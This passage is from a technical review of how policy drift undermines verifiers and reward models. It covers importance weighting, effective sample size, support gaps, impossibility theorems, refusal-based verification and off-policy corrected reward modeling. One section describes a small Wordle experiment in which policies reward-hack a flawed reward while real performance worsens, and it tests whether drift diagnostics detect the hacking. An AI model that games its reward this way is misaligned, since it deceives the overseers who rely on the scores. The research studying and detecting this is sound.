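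Chatterjee and Diaconis have no proof that ESS has the same weakness, but it can't be trusted at 10 nats. The formula never returns less than 1, so it would give an ESS of a few labels when the true value is practically zero. They suggest using the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, although they also give an example where it fails. They doubt that estimates of KL divergence would do any better, because in their setting researchers can sample only from P. Developers of a verifier can also sample from the current policy, so KL divergence is a safer starting point for them.

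### Drift measured on real policies

Landesberg and Narayan measured ESS on 4,961 chat prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the old policy. Changing only its system prompt reduced ESS to 0.6% of the sample, or about 30 responses. Replacing the Llama model with a 405-billion-parameter model gave 0.7%. Some of this loss was measurement error. When they compared the old policy with itself, ESS should have been 100% but was 26%, perhaps because of differences in tokenisation or inconsistent results from the service that ran the model. Under the normal assumption, even independent errors of about 5% per token would reduce ESS to 26% over 500 tokens.

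Smoothing the weights then raised ESS above 80% for every policy, but the smoothed weights ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. A high ESS is therefore reassuring only if it is computed from the raw weights.

The same experiment shows that drift is only loosely related to a scorer's accuracy. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a cheap model's scores against a stronger model's, using the old policy's responses, and tested whether the calibrated scores were still right on average for other policies. The new system prompt, the larger model, and a policy designed to give bad, confusing answers all had an ESS below 1%. The calibrated scores showed no detectable bias for the first two, but were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the third.

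A 2026 post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, examines whether drift can at least reveal reward hacking, in which a policy learns to score higher on a flawed reward while its real performance gets worse. The author trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to play the word-guessing game Wordle with 156 possible words, few enough to compute every probability exactly. The flawed reward gave more points for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. Real performance meant how often and how quickly the policy found the word. The author recorded 2,000 games by a well-behaved policy, with 15% random guesses mixed in, and used them to evaluate the other policies.

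| Policy | ESS as a fraction of 2,000 games | Share of guesses that the old policy made only at random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed reward but not hacked | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Degraded | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Improved | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Hacked (three policies) | 0.00 | 0.15–0.16 |

ESS fell to zero for all three hacked policies, including one that solved more games than the well-behaved policy but took longer over them. It also fell to 0.03 for the improved policy, whose real score was twice that of the well-behaved one. The lowest acceptable value, set in advance, was 0.05, a threshold that rejects the improved policy and accepts the degraded one. Another policy with an ESS of 0.00 seemed hacked at first, but its real score hardly changed when the training was repeated.

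The threshold was a good test of whether the old games could still be used. Above it, weighted estimates of the flawed reward were within about 0.015 of the directly measured values. Below it, the estimates were erratic. The estimate for one hacked policy was correct to three decimal places, while the estimate for another was off by 0.12.

The experiment also compared a hacked policy with a harmless one whose weights had a similar variance. None of the six diagnostics, including ESS, met the preset standard for detecting hacking rather than distance. The share of guesses that the old policy made only at random did separate the harmless policies from the rest. However, the experiment didn't include a hacked policy that keeps to familiar words or a harmless one with unusual preferences, and either could break the pattern. It used one tiny model, one random seed and one flawed reward for the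 hacked policies. Those policies learned by copying a scripted player, after seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning had failed. The zeros might not recur elsewhere, but even at this small scale, the improved policy shows that a low ESS is not proof of harm.

### What a drift number can flag

KL divergence and ESS depend only on P and Q, so they don't show where the verifier makes mistakes. In the division example, the current policy is only 0.78 nats from the old one, closer than any of the three checkpoints, but the verifier's error has risen from 1% to 30%. The normality assumption would give an upper bound of 22%, which is too low because the weights in that example are far from normal. If training had instead removed the divisions, the drift would be 0.01 nats and the error would be zero. A policy that changed only its phrasing could move 10 nats without affecting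 a verifier that ignores phrasing.

A large drift therefore means that the old labels can no longer measure the verifier's error. It is a reason to collect new labels, but it isn't evidence that the verifier has got worse. A small drift does limit the error, but the limit is low enough to rely on only when the drift is well below 1 nat. The developers can reweight their old labels for the 1-nat checkpoint, should expect little help from them at 3 nats, and need new ones at 10 nats. Even at 1 nat, reweighting assumes that the 10,000 old solutions include some of every kind the checkpoint now writes, and the drift measure can't confirm this because it is an average over whole outputs.

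## Finding outputs the training data never covered

The weighting identity, err_Q(h) = E_P[w e], depends on the support condition:

P(x) > 0 wherever Q(x) > 0

The support of P, the set of inputs to which P gives positive probability, must contain the support of Q.

### What a gap in the support leaves unknown

Suppose the current policy puts a total probability of m on outputs that the old policy never writes. The verifier's error is then

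err_Q(h) = E_P[w e] + (sum of Q(x) e(x) over outputs with P(x) = 0)

Old labels can estimate only E_P[w e]. The remaining sum is zero if the verifier judges every uncovered output correctly, and m if it misjudges them all, so

E_P[w e] ≤ err_Q(h) ≤ E_P[w e] + m

If a fifth of the current outputs are uncovered and the verifier is wrong on 1% of the others, its overall error is between 0.8% and 20.8%. More labels on outputs from P won't narrow that range, because P doesn't determine the labels outside its support. According to *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023), covariate shift and the support condition together are enough to determine the error on Q, but covariate shift alone is not.

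### Positive probability and effective coverage

Ackermann and colleagues argue that language models always meet the support condition, because the softmax in the last layer never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The old policy therefore gives every string a positive probability. They use this to prove that a reward model trained with importance weights approaches the best available one for the current policy as the number of labelled comparisons grows.

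The argument has exceptions. Many developers sample with settings that discard the least likely tokens, which makes some probabilities exactly zero. The softmax also covers only outputs, so a new kind of problem can still lie outside P. But the main difficulty is that the result concerns the limit of unlimited data. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues derive is proportional to the largest weight, W. One of its terms is

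W × (largest possible loss) × √((2/n) ln(2/δ))

where n is the number of labelled comparisons and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 comparisons, a largest weight of 20,000 and δ = 5%, this term is 543 times the largest possible loss. Reducing it to 1% of that loss would take about 30 trillion comparisons.

A weight can plausibly reach 20,000. Suppose the old policy used complex numbers to solve geometry problems 0.001% of the time, and the current policy does so 20% of the time. A sample of 10,000 old solutions contains 0.1 examples of this method on average, and about 90% of such samples contain none. In that case, the labels give no direct evidence of how well the verifier judges the method, so its error rate on current outputs is uncertain by up to 20 percentage points. If the sample does contain the method, it probably has only one example, and the estimate for a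 fifth of the current outputs depends on that one label.

The usual drift measures can miss this problem. If nothing else has changed, the KL divergence is only 1.8 nats, and the exp(KL) rule suggests that about six samples are enough. The true effective sample size is 2.5, but for a sample without the method, the formula returns 10,000 because every weight is the same, 0.8.

The average weight does reveal the gap here, because it is 0.8 instead of 1, and the shortfall is the missing 20%. This check works if the other weights don't vary much. If log w is normally distributed, as assumed, the average has a standard error of 0.025 for the 1-nat checkpoint but 0.2 for the 3-nat checkpoint, which is large enough to hide a gap of this size.

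For a better check, developers can sample outputs from the current policy, compute w for each, and count how many have a weight above n, the number of old labels. The old data effectively doesn't cover that share of the current policy's outputs, even though each of them has positive probability under P. To see why, let A be the set of all outputs with a weight above n. Every output in A is more than n times as probable under Q as under P, so P(A) is less than Q(A)/n. A sample of n old solutions therefore contains, on average, less than one output from A.

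| Checkpoint | Outputs with a weight above 10,000, if log w is normal | Largest possible share for a method with an old probability of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | practically none | 12% |
| 3 nats | 0.6% | 31% |
| 10 nats | 57% | 90% |

The last column drops the normality assumption and uses only the fact that grouping outputs by method can't increase the KL divergence. Even the 1-nat checkpoint could therefore produce 12% of its solutions with a method that the old labels almost certainly miss. That is a good reason to measure the weights directly. Someone then has to read a few dozen of the high-weight solutions to see whether they contain new mathematics or just new wording.

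### The impossibility theorems

Perhaps a cleverer learner could do better by studying the current policy's unlabelled outputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine what such a learner would have to assume. Let H, the hypothesis class, be the set of verifiers that the training procedure can return. The paper considers three assumptions:

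- Covariate shift holds.
- The domain divergence is small, meaning that P and Q differ little in any way that the verifiers in H can express.
- The joint error λ is small, meaning that some single verifier in H has a low error on both P and Q.

Earlier work proved that a small domain divergence and a small λ are together sufficient for domain adaptation. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the covariate shift assumption can't replace either condition.

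A counterexample shows what can happen without the assumption of a small λ. It uses evenly spaced points on a line, with the odd-numbered points as the old inputs and the even-numbered points as the new ones. H contains only threshold rules, which accept everything to the left of some point. Any interval contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the domain divergence is tiny. All the odd points have the label 0. The even points could all be 0 or all be 1, and covariate shift holds in both cases because no point is both odd and even. The learner receives the same data either way, so its error rates on the new inputs in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or higher.

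For a verifier, the odd and even points correspond to solutions from two policies that no verifier in H can distinguish. Suppose the verifiers in H depend only on length, layout and vocabulary. The current policy's solutions might match the old ones on all three and still contain a new kind of mistake. The domain divergence would then be close to zero while the verifier's error was very high.

The other theorem keeps λ small but lets P and Q differ. In its construction, old inputs cover a line from 0 to 1, and new inputs lie only in the last 1% of it. Old inputs are labelled 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and 1 everywhere else. Within the last 1%, old and new points alternate as before, and the new points are labelled either all 1 or all 0. If they are 1, accepting everything has an error of 2% on P and none on Q. If they are 0, rejecting everything beyond 0.97 has an error of 1% on P and none on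 Q. A good verifier exists in both cases, but a learner can't tell from the data which one it is. Ordinary training picks the verifier that rejects everything beyond 0.97, and reweighting towards Q picks the one that accepts everything. Each labels every new input correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other.

A similar problem would arise if 1% of the old solutions cited a published theorem without proving it, and the current policy did this in every solution. Graders would have accepted the old citations because they were accurate. The new ones could all be accurate or all be invented, and a verifier that can't look up theorems couldn't tell which.

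These constructions violate the support condition, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the uncovered points a very small probability changes nothing important. The softmax argument is weak for the same reason. They add that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input rarely appears in both the training and test samples, so almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift. Possible 500-token solutions also far outnumber the samples, so the same problem applies to them.

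Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, go further and assume good coverage as well. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. Covariate shift holds, no importance weight exceeds 2, and the learner knows a very simple class containing a rule that is perfect on Q. Even so, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with a failure probability of at most δ if the old and new samples together number fewer than

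√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible inputs)

The square root comes from the same mathematics as the birthday problem. Suppose P is uniform over all inputs, half of which are correct in no discernible pattern, and Q is uniform over either the correct half or the incorrect half. The simple class contains two verifiers, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, and one of them is perfect on Q. To tell which one, the learner needs an input from Q that also appears among the labelled inputs from P. With a trillion possible inputs and ε and δ both at 10%, the formula requires about 775,000 samples. With 500-token solutions and only two choices for each token, it requires more than 10⁷⁵.

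This theorem shows that bounded weights aren't enough to make adaptation easy, but it is less of a problem for the verifier in the running example than it might seem. If no weight exceeds W, then err_Q(h) can't exceed W × err_P(h), as Ben-David also notes. If a verifier has an error of 1% on P and the weights are at most 2, its error on Q is at most 2%, however many possible inputs there are. The theorem applies when developers know a simple rule for the current policy's outputs but have no verifier that is accurate on the old ones. In the running example, the problem is the size of the weights, since a W of 20,000 makes the bound W × err_P(h) vacuous.

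Ben-David and Urner require an enormous sample, but they prove that in some settings most of it can be unlabelled outputs from Q. Progress since then has been slow, and *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Blasiok, 2026) still describes the theoretical guarantees for such algorithms as sparse.

### What lets a verifier extrapolate

Verifiers can judge texts that nobody has labelled because correctness follows patterns, whereas the impossibility theorems let labels be arbitrary wherever the learner can't see them. Without this ability, verifiers would be useless even on the old policy. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a guarantee without overlap between the two distributions requires knowing the form of the labelling rule in advance.

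One such pattern is smoothness, which means that similar inputs usually have the same label. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, uses a version called probabilistic Lipschitzness, in which the boundaries between labels mostly run through regions where few inputs occur. For a rule that copies the label of the nearest old example, Ben-David gives an error bound that combines smoothness with a limit on how thinly P covers the regions where Q is common. One term of the bound is proportional to

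(1/n)^(1/(k+1))

where n is the number of old labels and k is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 labels, this factor is 0.01 in one dimension, 0.43 in ten and 0.91 in a hundred. Numerical representations of text commonly have hundreds of dimensions or more, so the guarantee improves hardly at all with more data. Solutions that differ by one minus sign also violate smoothness.

A simple true rule inside H can support much longer extrapolation. Suppose graders accept numerical answers within 1% of the exact value, and H contains only rules that accept answers up to some cut-off. Old answers that are up to 5% off are enough to locate the cut-off, and they also settle the verdict on an answer that is 50% off, though the old policy never gave one. If H also contains rules that accept a second, separate range, the old labels no longer settle that verdict. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning*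 (2024) measures this with a quantity called the weak modulus of transfer. If the true rule is in H, it amounts to the following:

δ(ε) = the largest err_Q(h) among verifiers h in H with err_P(h) ≤ ε

In the example, δ(ε) is small for the cut-off rules, but can reach 100% for the larger class if all the new answers lie in the second range. A large neural network can represent many rules that agree on the old data, so its δ(ε) is probably large unless the training process favours the right ones.

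Shared reasoning steps are perhaps the most plausible reason a verifier could extrapolate. If each of the 10,000 solutions has 20 steps, the training data contain 200,000 steps, and a type of step that makes up one in a thousand appears about 200 times. A new method may just combine familiar steps in a new order. If a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are valid, a verifier that misjudges 0.1% of steps misjudges at most 2% of 20-step solutions. But this assumes the verifier is equally reliable when those steps appear in a new setting. For example, dividing by x is valid only if x can't be zero, and the reason it can't be zero may be several lines earlier, in a kind of argument that wasn't in the training data.

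Data from P alone can't confirm any of these assumptions, because reversing a rule's verdicts on every uncovered output doesn't change how well it fits the old labels. Developers can still run a useful test by removing every old solution that uses some known method, retraining the verifier, and testing it on the removed solutions. A poor result is a clear warning, but a good one is only encouraging, because the current policy's new method may differ more from the old methods than they differ from each other.

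Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that the classical theorems give too much weight to rare, hard cases. They propose averaging over a probability distribution of possible situations, each with its own P, Q and labelling rule. The best learner then gives each input its most probable label given the data, and the remaining uncertainty about labels on Q sets a lower limit on any learner's average error. For the complex-number method, suppose the developers think there is a 90% chance that all solutions using it are correct and a 10% chance that all are wrong. Accepting them would add either 0 or 20 percentage points to the error, with an expected addition of 2. That may be the right decision, but it rests on the developers' own judgement that the chance is 90%.

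### Refusing to judge

Instead of extrapolating, a verifier can refuse to judge some outputs and pass them to a person or a slower check. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for this approach that holds for every P and Q, with no support condition. It does require the same labelling rule for both policies, and that rule must be in H. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses n labelled old outputs and n unlabelled current ones:

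1. Train a verifier h on the labelled outputs.
2. Search H for another verifier that agrees with h on all the old outputs but disagrees with it on as many of the current ones as possible.
3. Refuse every output on which the two disagree, and repeat the search on the rest. Stop when no such verifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the current outputs.

The true rule is itself one of the verifiers in H that fit the old labels. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the current outputs, the search would have found the true rule or something that disagreed with h even more, and the algorithm would have continued. It also never refuses an output in the training data, so it should seldom refuse new outputs from the old policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

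share of current outputs misjudged ≤ 2ε

share of old-policy outputs refused ≤ ε

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its verifiers can label in every possible way. With 10,000 labelled outputs, 10,000 unlabelled outputs and δ = 5%, a class with d = 1 gives at most 19% misjudged and 9% refused. With d = 10, the limits are 57% and 29%, and lowering them to 2% and 1% would take about 14 million outputs of each kind. The VC dimension of a neural network usually grows at least as fast as its number of parameters, so for a verifier with billions of parameters the formula gives no useful limit at any realistic sample size. A better algorithm can't help much in the worst case, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and distributions, errors plus refusals must be at least proportional to √(d/n), even with unlimited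 unlabelled outputs, whereas ordinary learning with P = Q achieves roughly d/n.

The guarantee can't cap refusals on the current policy, since all of that policy's outputs might be new. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the share refused under Q is at most the share refused under P plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outputs. In the complex-number example that distance is 20%, so a verifier that refuses 1% of the old policy's outputs refuses at most 21% of the current ones. For the three checkpoints, the normal assumption gives distances of 52%, 78% and 97%. These distances only give upper limits, and Rejectron could refuse far less, because it doesn't refuse an output merely for being new. It keeps a new phrasing if every verifier in H that fits the old labels gives that phrasing the same verdict.

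Another result limits refusals on familiar work. Refused outputs with a weight of at most Λ make up a share of all current outputs that is at most Λ times the share refused under P. In the example, solutions by the old methods have a weight of 0.8, so needless refusals of these solutions would make up at most 0.8% of all current outputs. Almost all the refused solutions would use the new method. Refusing them protects users from the method's mistakes, but if the method solves problems that the old policy couldn't, the system also loses most of the improvement until someone labels some of the refused solutions.

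A verifier's developers can easily get unlabelled outputs by running the current policy. They need new ones for each checkpoint, because a refusal rule built from last month's outputs carries no guarantee for today's. They could also pool the outputs of all three checkpoints and the old policy, but the guarantee for each would be about four times weaker.

An experiment on handwritten letters shows why the current outputs matter. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then tested them on a set in which half the images were near-copies of letters a classifier had misclassified. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to refuse from the training data alone, refused 24% of this set and still had an error rate of 77%. A simplified version of their new method trained a second model to tell training images from test images, and refused images that were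 clearly from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on the test set and refused few of the original letters. SelectiveNet also did well on a set that mixed in capital letters, where its error rate was 0.8%, but it refused 46% of the images.

The guarantee weakens if no verifier in H is perfect. Suppose the best one has an error of up to η on both P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee that the error on Q and the refusal rate on P are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that bound is about 3.5%, so even with unlimited data the developers couldn't count on keeping the error at 1% while refusing only 1% of familiar outputs.

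## Reweighting the verifier's training data

If the old solutions cover what a checkpoint writes, the developers can try to retrain the verifier for that checkpoint without buying labels. Ordinary training looks for the verifier with the lowest average loss on the old solutions, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the label. Importance-weighted training changes one step:

1. Compute w(x) for every labelled old solution from the two policies' token probabilities.
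2. Find the verifier h in H that minimises (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).
3. Recompute the weights and retrain when the policy has moved again.

The average in step 2 is an unbiased estimate of any fixed verifier's loss on Q, by the weighting identity. But the verifier with the lowest weighted average isn't necessarily better than one trained without weights.

### When weights change which verifier wins

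Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift showed that weighting helps when H is misspecified, meaning that no verifier in H matches the true P(y | x). If one does match, unweighted training finds it, given enough data.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, proves that changing how often inputs occur cannot make any rule better than the one that predicts the true label probabilities. The proof covers verifiers that output probabilities and use the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual label. On any single input, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, because any other prediction adds the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, which is never negative. Predicting the true probabilities therefore gives the lowest possible loss on every input, and so the lowest average loss however often each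 input occurs.

If the class H is misspecified, every verifier in it misjudges some solutions, and the weights influence which ones. Suppose the verifiers in H can detect that a solution divides by an expression, but not whether it first rules out that the expression is zero. Suppose also that they judge everything else correctly.

| Solutions | Old policy | Current policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
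| Division with zero ruled out (correct) | 8% | 5% | 0.625 |
| Division without the check (incorrect) | 2% | 25% | 12.5 |
| No such division | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |

Unweighted training produces a verifier that accepts all the divisions, because accepting them gives an error of only 2% on the old policy, while rejecting them would give 8%. This verifier has an error of 25% on the current policy. Weighted training produces a verifier that rejects all the divisions and has an error of 5% on the current policy. If H contained a verifier that could recognise the check, both methods would select it and both errors would be zero.

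In the well-specified case, weights usually just add noise. Suppose the verifier has one number left to learn, such as the probability that a certain kind of argument is valid, and this number is the same for all 10,000 old solutions. An unweighted estimate uses all 10,000, but the weights for the 1-nat checkpoint reduce the effective sample size to 1,350, which makes the standard error 2.7 times as large.

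*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a general version of this for a large set of well-specified problems. The excess loss of unweighted training on Q shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/n

and no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. I_P and I_Q are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much a typical label from each distribution reveals about each of the model's parameters. Without drift, the trace is simply the number of parameters. If a parameter matters only for a method that has gone from 0.1% of solutions to 20%, it contributes about 200 to the trace instead of 1. Drift therefore still costs accuracy, and weighting can't avoid that cost.

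There is an exception for more flexible models. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) analyzes kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. When the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment, unweighted training still converges to the truth, but its guaranteed rate is slower than the best possible. Weighted training reaches the best rate up to logarithmic factors.

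### What misspecification can cost

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies misspecified classes in which some model is within ε of the truth on every input. It proves that, even with unlimited old data, unweighted training can choose a model from such a class whose squared error on Q is almost W × ε², where W is the largest weight.

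The construction needs only two candidate models. For example, suppose one verifier's predicted probability is off by 0.1 on every solution, while the other is exactly right on 95% of old solutions and off by about 0.45 on the remaining 5%. Both have an average squared error of about 0.01 on P, so unweighted training can select the second verifier if its error is even slightly lower. If the current policy writes only the kind of solution that the second verifier gets wrong, the average squared errors on Q are 0.01 for the first verifier and about 0.20 for the second. Weighted training would give those solutions a weight of 20 and select the first verifier.

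Amortila and colleagues also propose a method that needs neither weights nor any outputs from Q. It compares each pair of candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ substantially, so tiny gains elsewhere can't offset a model's large errors in one region. With unlimited data, it guarantees a squared error of at most 17ε², whatever the largest weight is. In the example, this bound is 0.17, hardly better than 0.20, but the advantage grows with W. The method doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, so it isn't yet an option for a verifier with billions of parameters.

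### Which case a large verifier resembles

A large neural network can represent a very wide range of rules, which suggests that it is nearly well specified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues use this in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) to explain why networks with more parameters than they need often perform better under covariate shift. But they also prove that flexibility alone doesn't make weights unnecessary. Their proof concerns kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that also serves as a theoretical model of very wide networks. If the true function lies outside its function class, the method converges to the best approximation for whichever distribution the weights represent, or for P if there are no weights.

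Some verifiers are clearly misspecified. A model that scores a long proof in a single pass may be unable to do the calculations needed to check it, and a small reward model may be unable to reproduce the preferences of a much larger judge. One sign of misspecification is that the verifier keeps misjudging some of its training solutions, however long it trains, even though careful graders agree on their labels. Fitting all the training labels is weaker evidence that a verifier is well specified, because a large network can memorise 10,000 labels without learning the rule behind them.

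The verifier in the running example has an error of only 1% on old solutions it wasn't trained on. If it is a large network that fits all its training data, its mistakes on a new checkpoint's solutions probably come mostly from having too few relevant training examples, and reweighting can't add more.

### How the second moment limits weighted training

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, bound the error of a verifier chosen by weighted training. For a class of |H| verifiers and a largest weight W, with probability at least 1 − δ, every verifier in H satisfies

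err_Q(h) ≤ (weighted error of h on the sample) + 2WL/(3n) + √(2 E_P[w²] L/n)

L = ln|H| + ln(1/δ)

In the division table, W is 12.5 and the second moment is 3.7. With 1,000 verifiers in H, 10,000 labels and δ = 5%, the last two terms of the bound add 9.4 percentage points to the weighted error, compared with 4.5 without drift. The weighted verifier has an error of 5%, so the bound guarantees an error of at most about 14%, which is informative but loose.

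The largest weight matters less than it seems, because the term containing it shrinks like 1/n, while the other term shrinks only like 1/√n. This helps because many harmless shifts have no largest weight. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with equal variance and means 0.05 standard deviations apart. The weight, which is the ratio of their densities, grows without limit, but only far out where neither distribution has much probability, and the second moment of the weights is just 1.0025.

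For unbounded weights, Cortes and colleagues replace the last two terms with

2^(5/4) × √E_P[w²] × ((p ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ))/n)^(3/8)

where p is the pseudo-dimension of the losses, a counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values. Even with p = 1, far below the value for any neural network, this adds 21 percentage points without drift, 57 at 1 nat and over 400 at 3 nats. Nobody could use it to approve a verifier. Its value is in identifying the quantity that controls the difficulty, and a matching lower bound supports that choice. If the weights are bounded and H includes a verifier that is always wrong, then, under a mild condition on the weights, there is a small but fixed probability that some verifier's weighted error differs from its true error by at least √((E_P[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

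In an experiment with points in a plane, the results depended sharply on the second moment of the weights. The labels were positive inside a circle, but the learner could use only straight lines touching that circle, so the class was misspecified. The training and target distributions were each mixtures of two round clusters. Weighted training worked when the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target ones. When they were 0.3 times as wide, its error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. The second moment is finite only if this ratio is above about 0.71. Below that, a few extreme points have enormous weights and determine which line the learner chooses. By the same reasoning, a new policy that is more varied than the old one is harder to correct for than one that is narrower.

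### Weights with less variance

Developers can accept some bias in exchange for weights that vary less. One way is to raise each weight to a power η between 0 and 1, which Shimodaira suggested. These flattened weights w^η are, up to a constant, the exact weights for an intermediate distribution proportional to P^(1−η) × Q^η. If log w is normally distributed, as the earlier calculations assumed, the effective fraction of the sample becomes

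exp(−2η² KL)

and the drift that remains between the intermediate distribution and Q is (1 − η)² × KL. For the 3-nat checkpoint, η = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 25 to about 2,200 and leaves a drift of 0.75 nats. That is a much better trade than either raw weights or none, provided that the class is misspecified enough for weights to matter at all.

Relative weights instead compare Q with a mixture of the two distributions:

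w/(α + (1 − α)w)

Relative importance weights can't exceed 1/(1 − α), so α = 0.9 gives a maximum of 10. Clipping is cruder and replaces every weight above some threshold with the threshold. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that an estimator trained with clipped weights can converge faster than one trained with the true weights if the threshold is well chosen.

In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are accurate rather than caused by estimation error. A verifier's weights are usually accurate because the developers compute them from known token probabilities. Under the normal assumption, the 1% of old solutions with the largest weights represent 18% of the 1-nat checkpoint's outputs and 55% of the 3-nat checkpoint's, so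 clipping them would remove much of the correction the weights are meant to make. Cortes and colleagues had more success sorting the weights into groups by size and replacing each weight with its group's average. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation, and learning converged faster than with raw weights.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Even accurate weights may have no lasting effect on a neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images and multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, this strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had gone for most weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image,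 compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. (The first figure used majority votes over nine starting values, which probably raised it a little.)

The cause lies in the loss. When a network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin m, the standard loss is roughly exp(−m). A weight changes this to

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. A network that classifies all its training data correctly can keep lowering the loss by scaling up every margin, and once the margins are in the hundreds, 5.5 hardly matters. For linear networks, earlier theorems show that the boundary then depends only on where the training points are. The margins in practical networks may not grow that far, but Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in several architectures. It persisted when they flipped 5% of the labels,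 because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no clear connection to the weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore the effect. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect. In the earlier case where divisions rose from 1% to 30% of solutions, developers could do this by keeping each old solution with probability w/30. About 333 of the 10,000 solutions would remain, 100 of them with divisions, so the method discards most of the labels.

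Most developers train verifiers for far fewer than 1,000 passes. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. The weights should therefore influence a briefly trained verifier, but how much depends on when training stops. The experiments weighted whole classes, so they don't show how quickly the effect of weights on individual solutions would fade.

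Later work has mostly confirmed the finding, though some of it also supports weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated a range of the experiments and again found that weighting had a significant effect early in training, which then faded. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) derived the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Gogolashvili and colleagues note that the same paper also supports weighting, with a bound on a weighted network's error. According to Kimura and Hino, the benefit of weighting in a finite training run depends on how the weights affect the margin and balance the two distributions.

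### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues applied weighted training to reward models in Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. Their argument distinguishes the reward-model parameters that are best for comparisons from the starting policy, θ°, from those that are best for comparisons from the current policy, θ*. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, ordinary training converges to θ°. By definition, θ° can't have a lower loss on the current policy than θ*, and it will usually have a higher one. Ordinary training is therefore inconsistent, meaning it doesn't converge to the right parameters even with unlimited data. The direction in which reinforcement learning moves the policy is then generally wrong too.

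Ackermann and colleagues recognise that this argument depends on misspecification, and they assume that no reward model in the class matches the human annotators. If one did, θ° and θ* would give the same preferences wherever the old policy has coverage, and unweighted training would be consistent.

Weighted training removes the inconsistency by multiplying the loss on each comparison by the product of its two replies' ratios. The theorem behind it limits how far the weighted reward model's loss on the current policy can exceed that of θ*. One term of that limit is the one that called for trillions of comparisons in the earlier example, and the other is

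4W × (Rademacher complexity)

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels, and it shrinks as n grows. Reweighting pairs lowers the effective sample size further because the KL divergences of the two replies add up. Under the normal assumption, 10,000 comparisons would have an effective sample size of about 180 at 1 nat per reply and less than one at 3 nats.

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be too slow, so the method works in rounds:

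1. Train the reward model on the old comparisons. In the first round, all weights are 1.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the round.
3. Compute new weights for the same old comparisons and retrain the reward model with them.
4. Reset the optimiser and the value function (the network that predicts future reward), and start the next round.

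No round uses new labels. Standard practice penalises KL distance from the original policy throughout, but step 2 moves the reference point of the penalty because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.

The main experiments replaced human annotators with a "gold" model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It labelled 278,496 pairs of replies from the starting policy, and the much smaller reward models learned from those labels. The gold model then judged how often the final policy's replies were better than reference replies from the dataset. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests.

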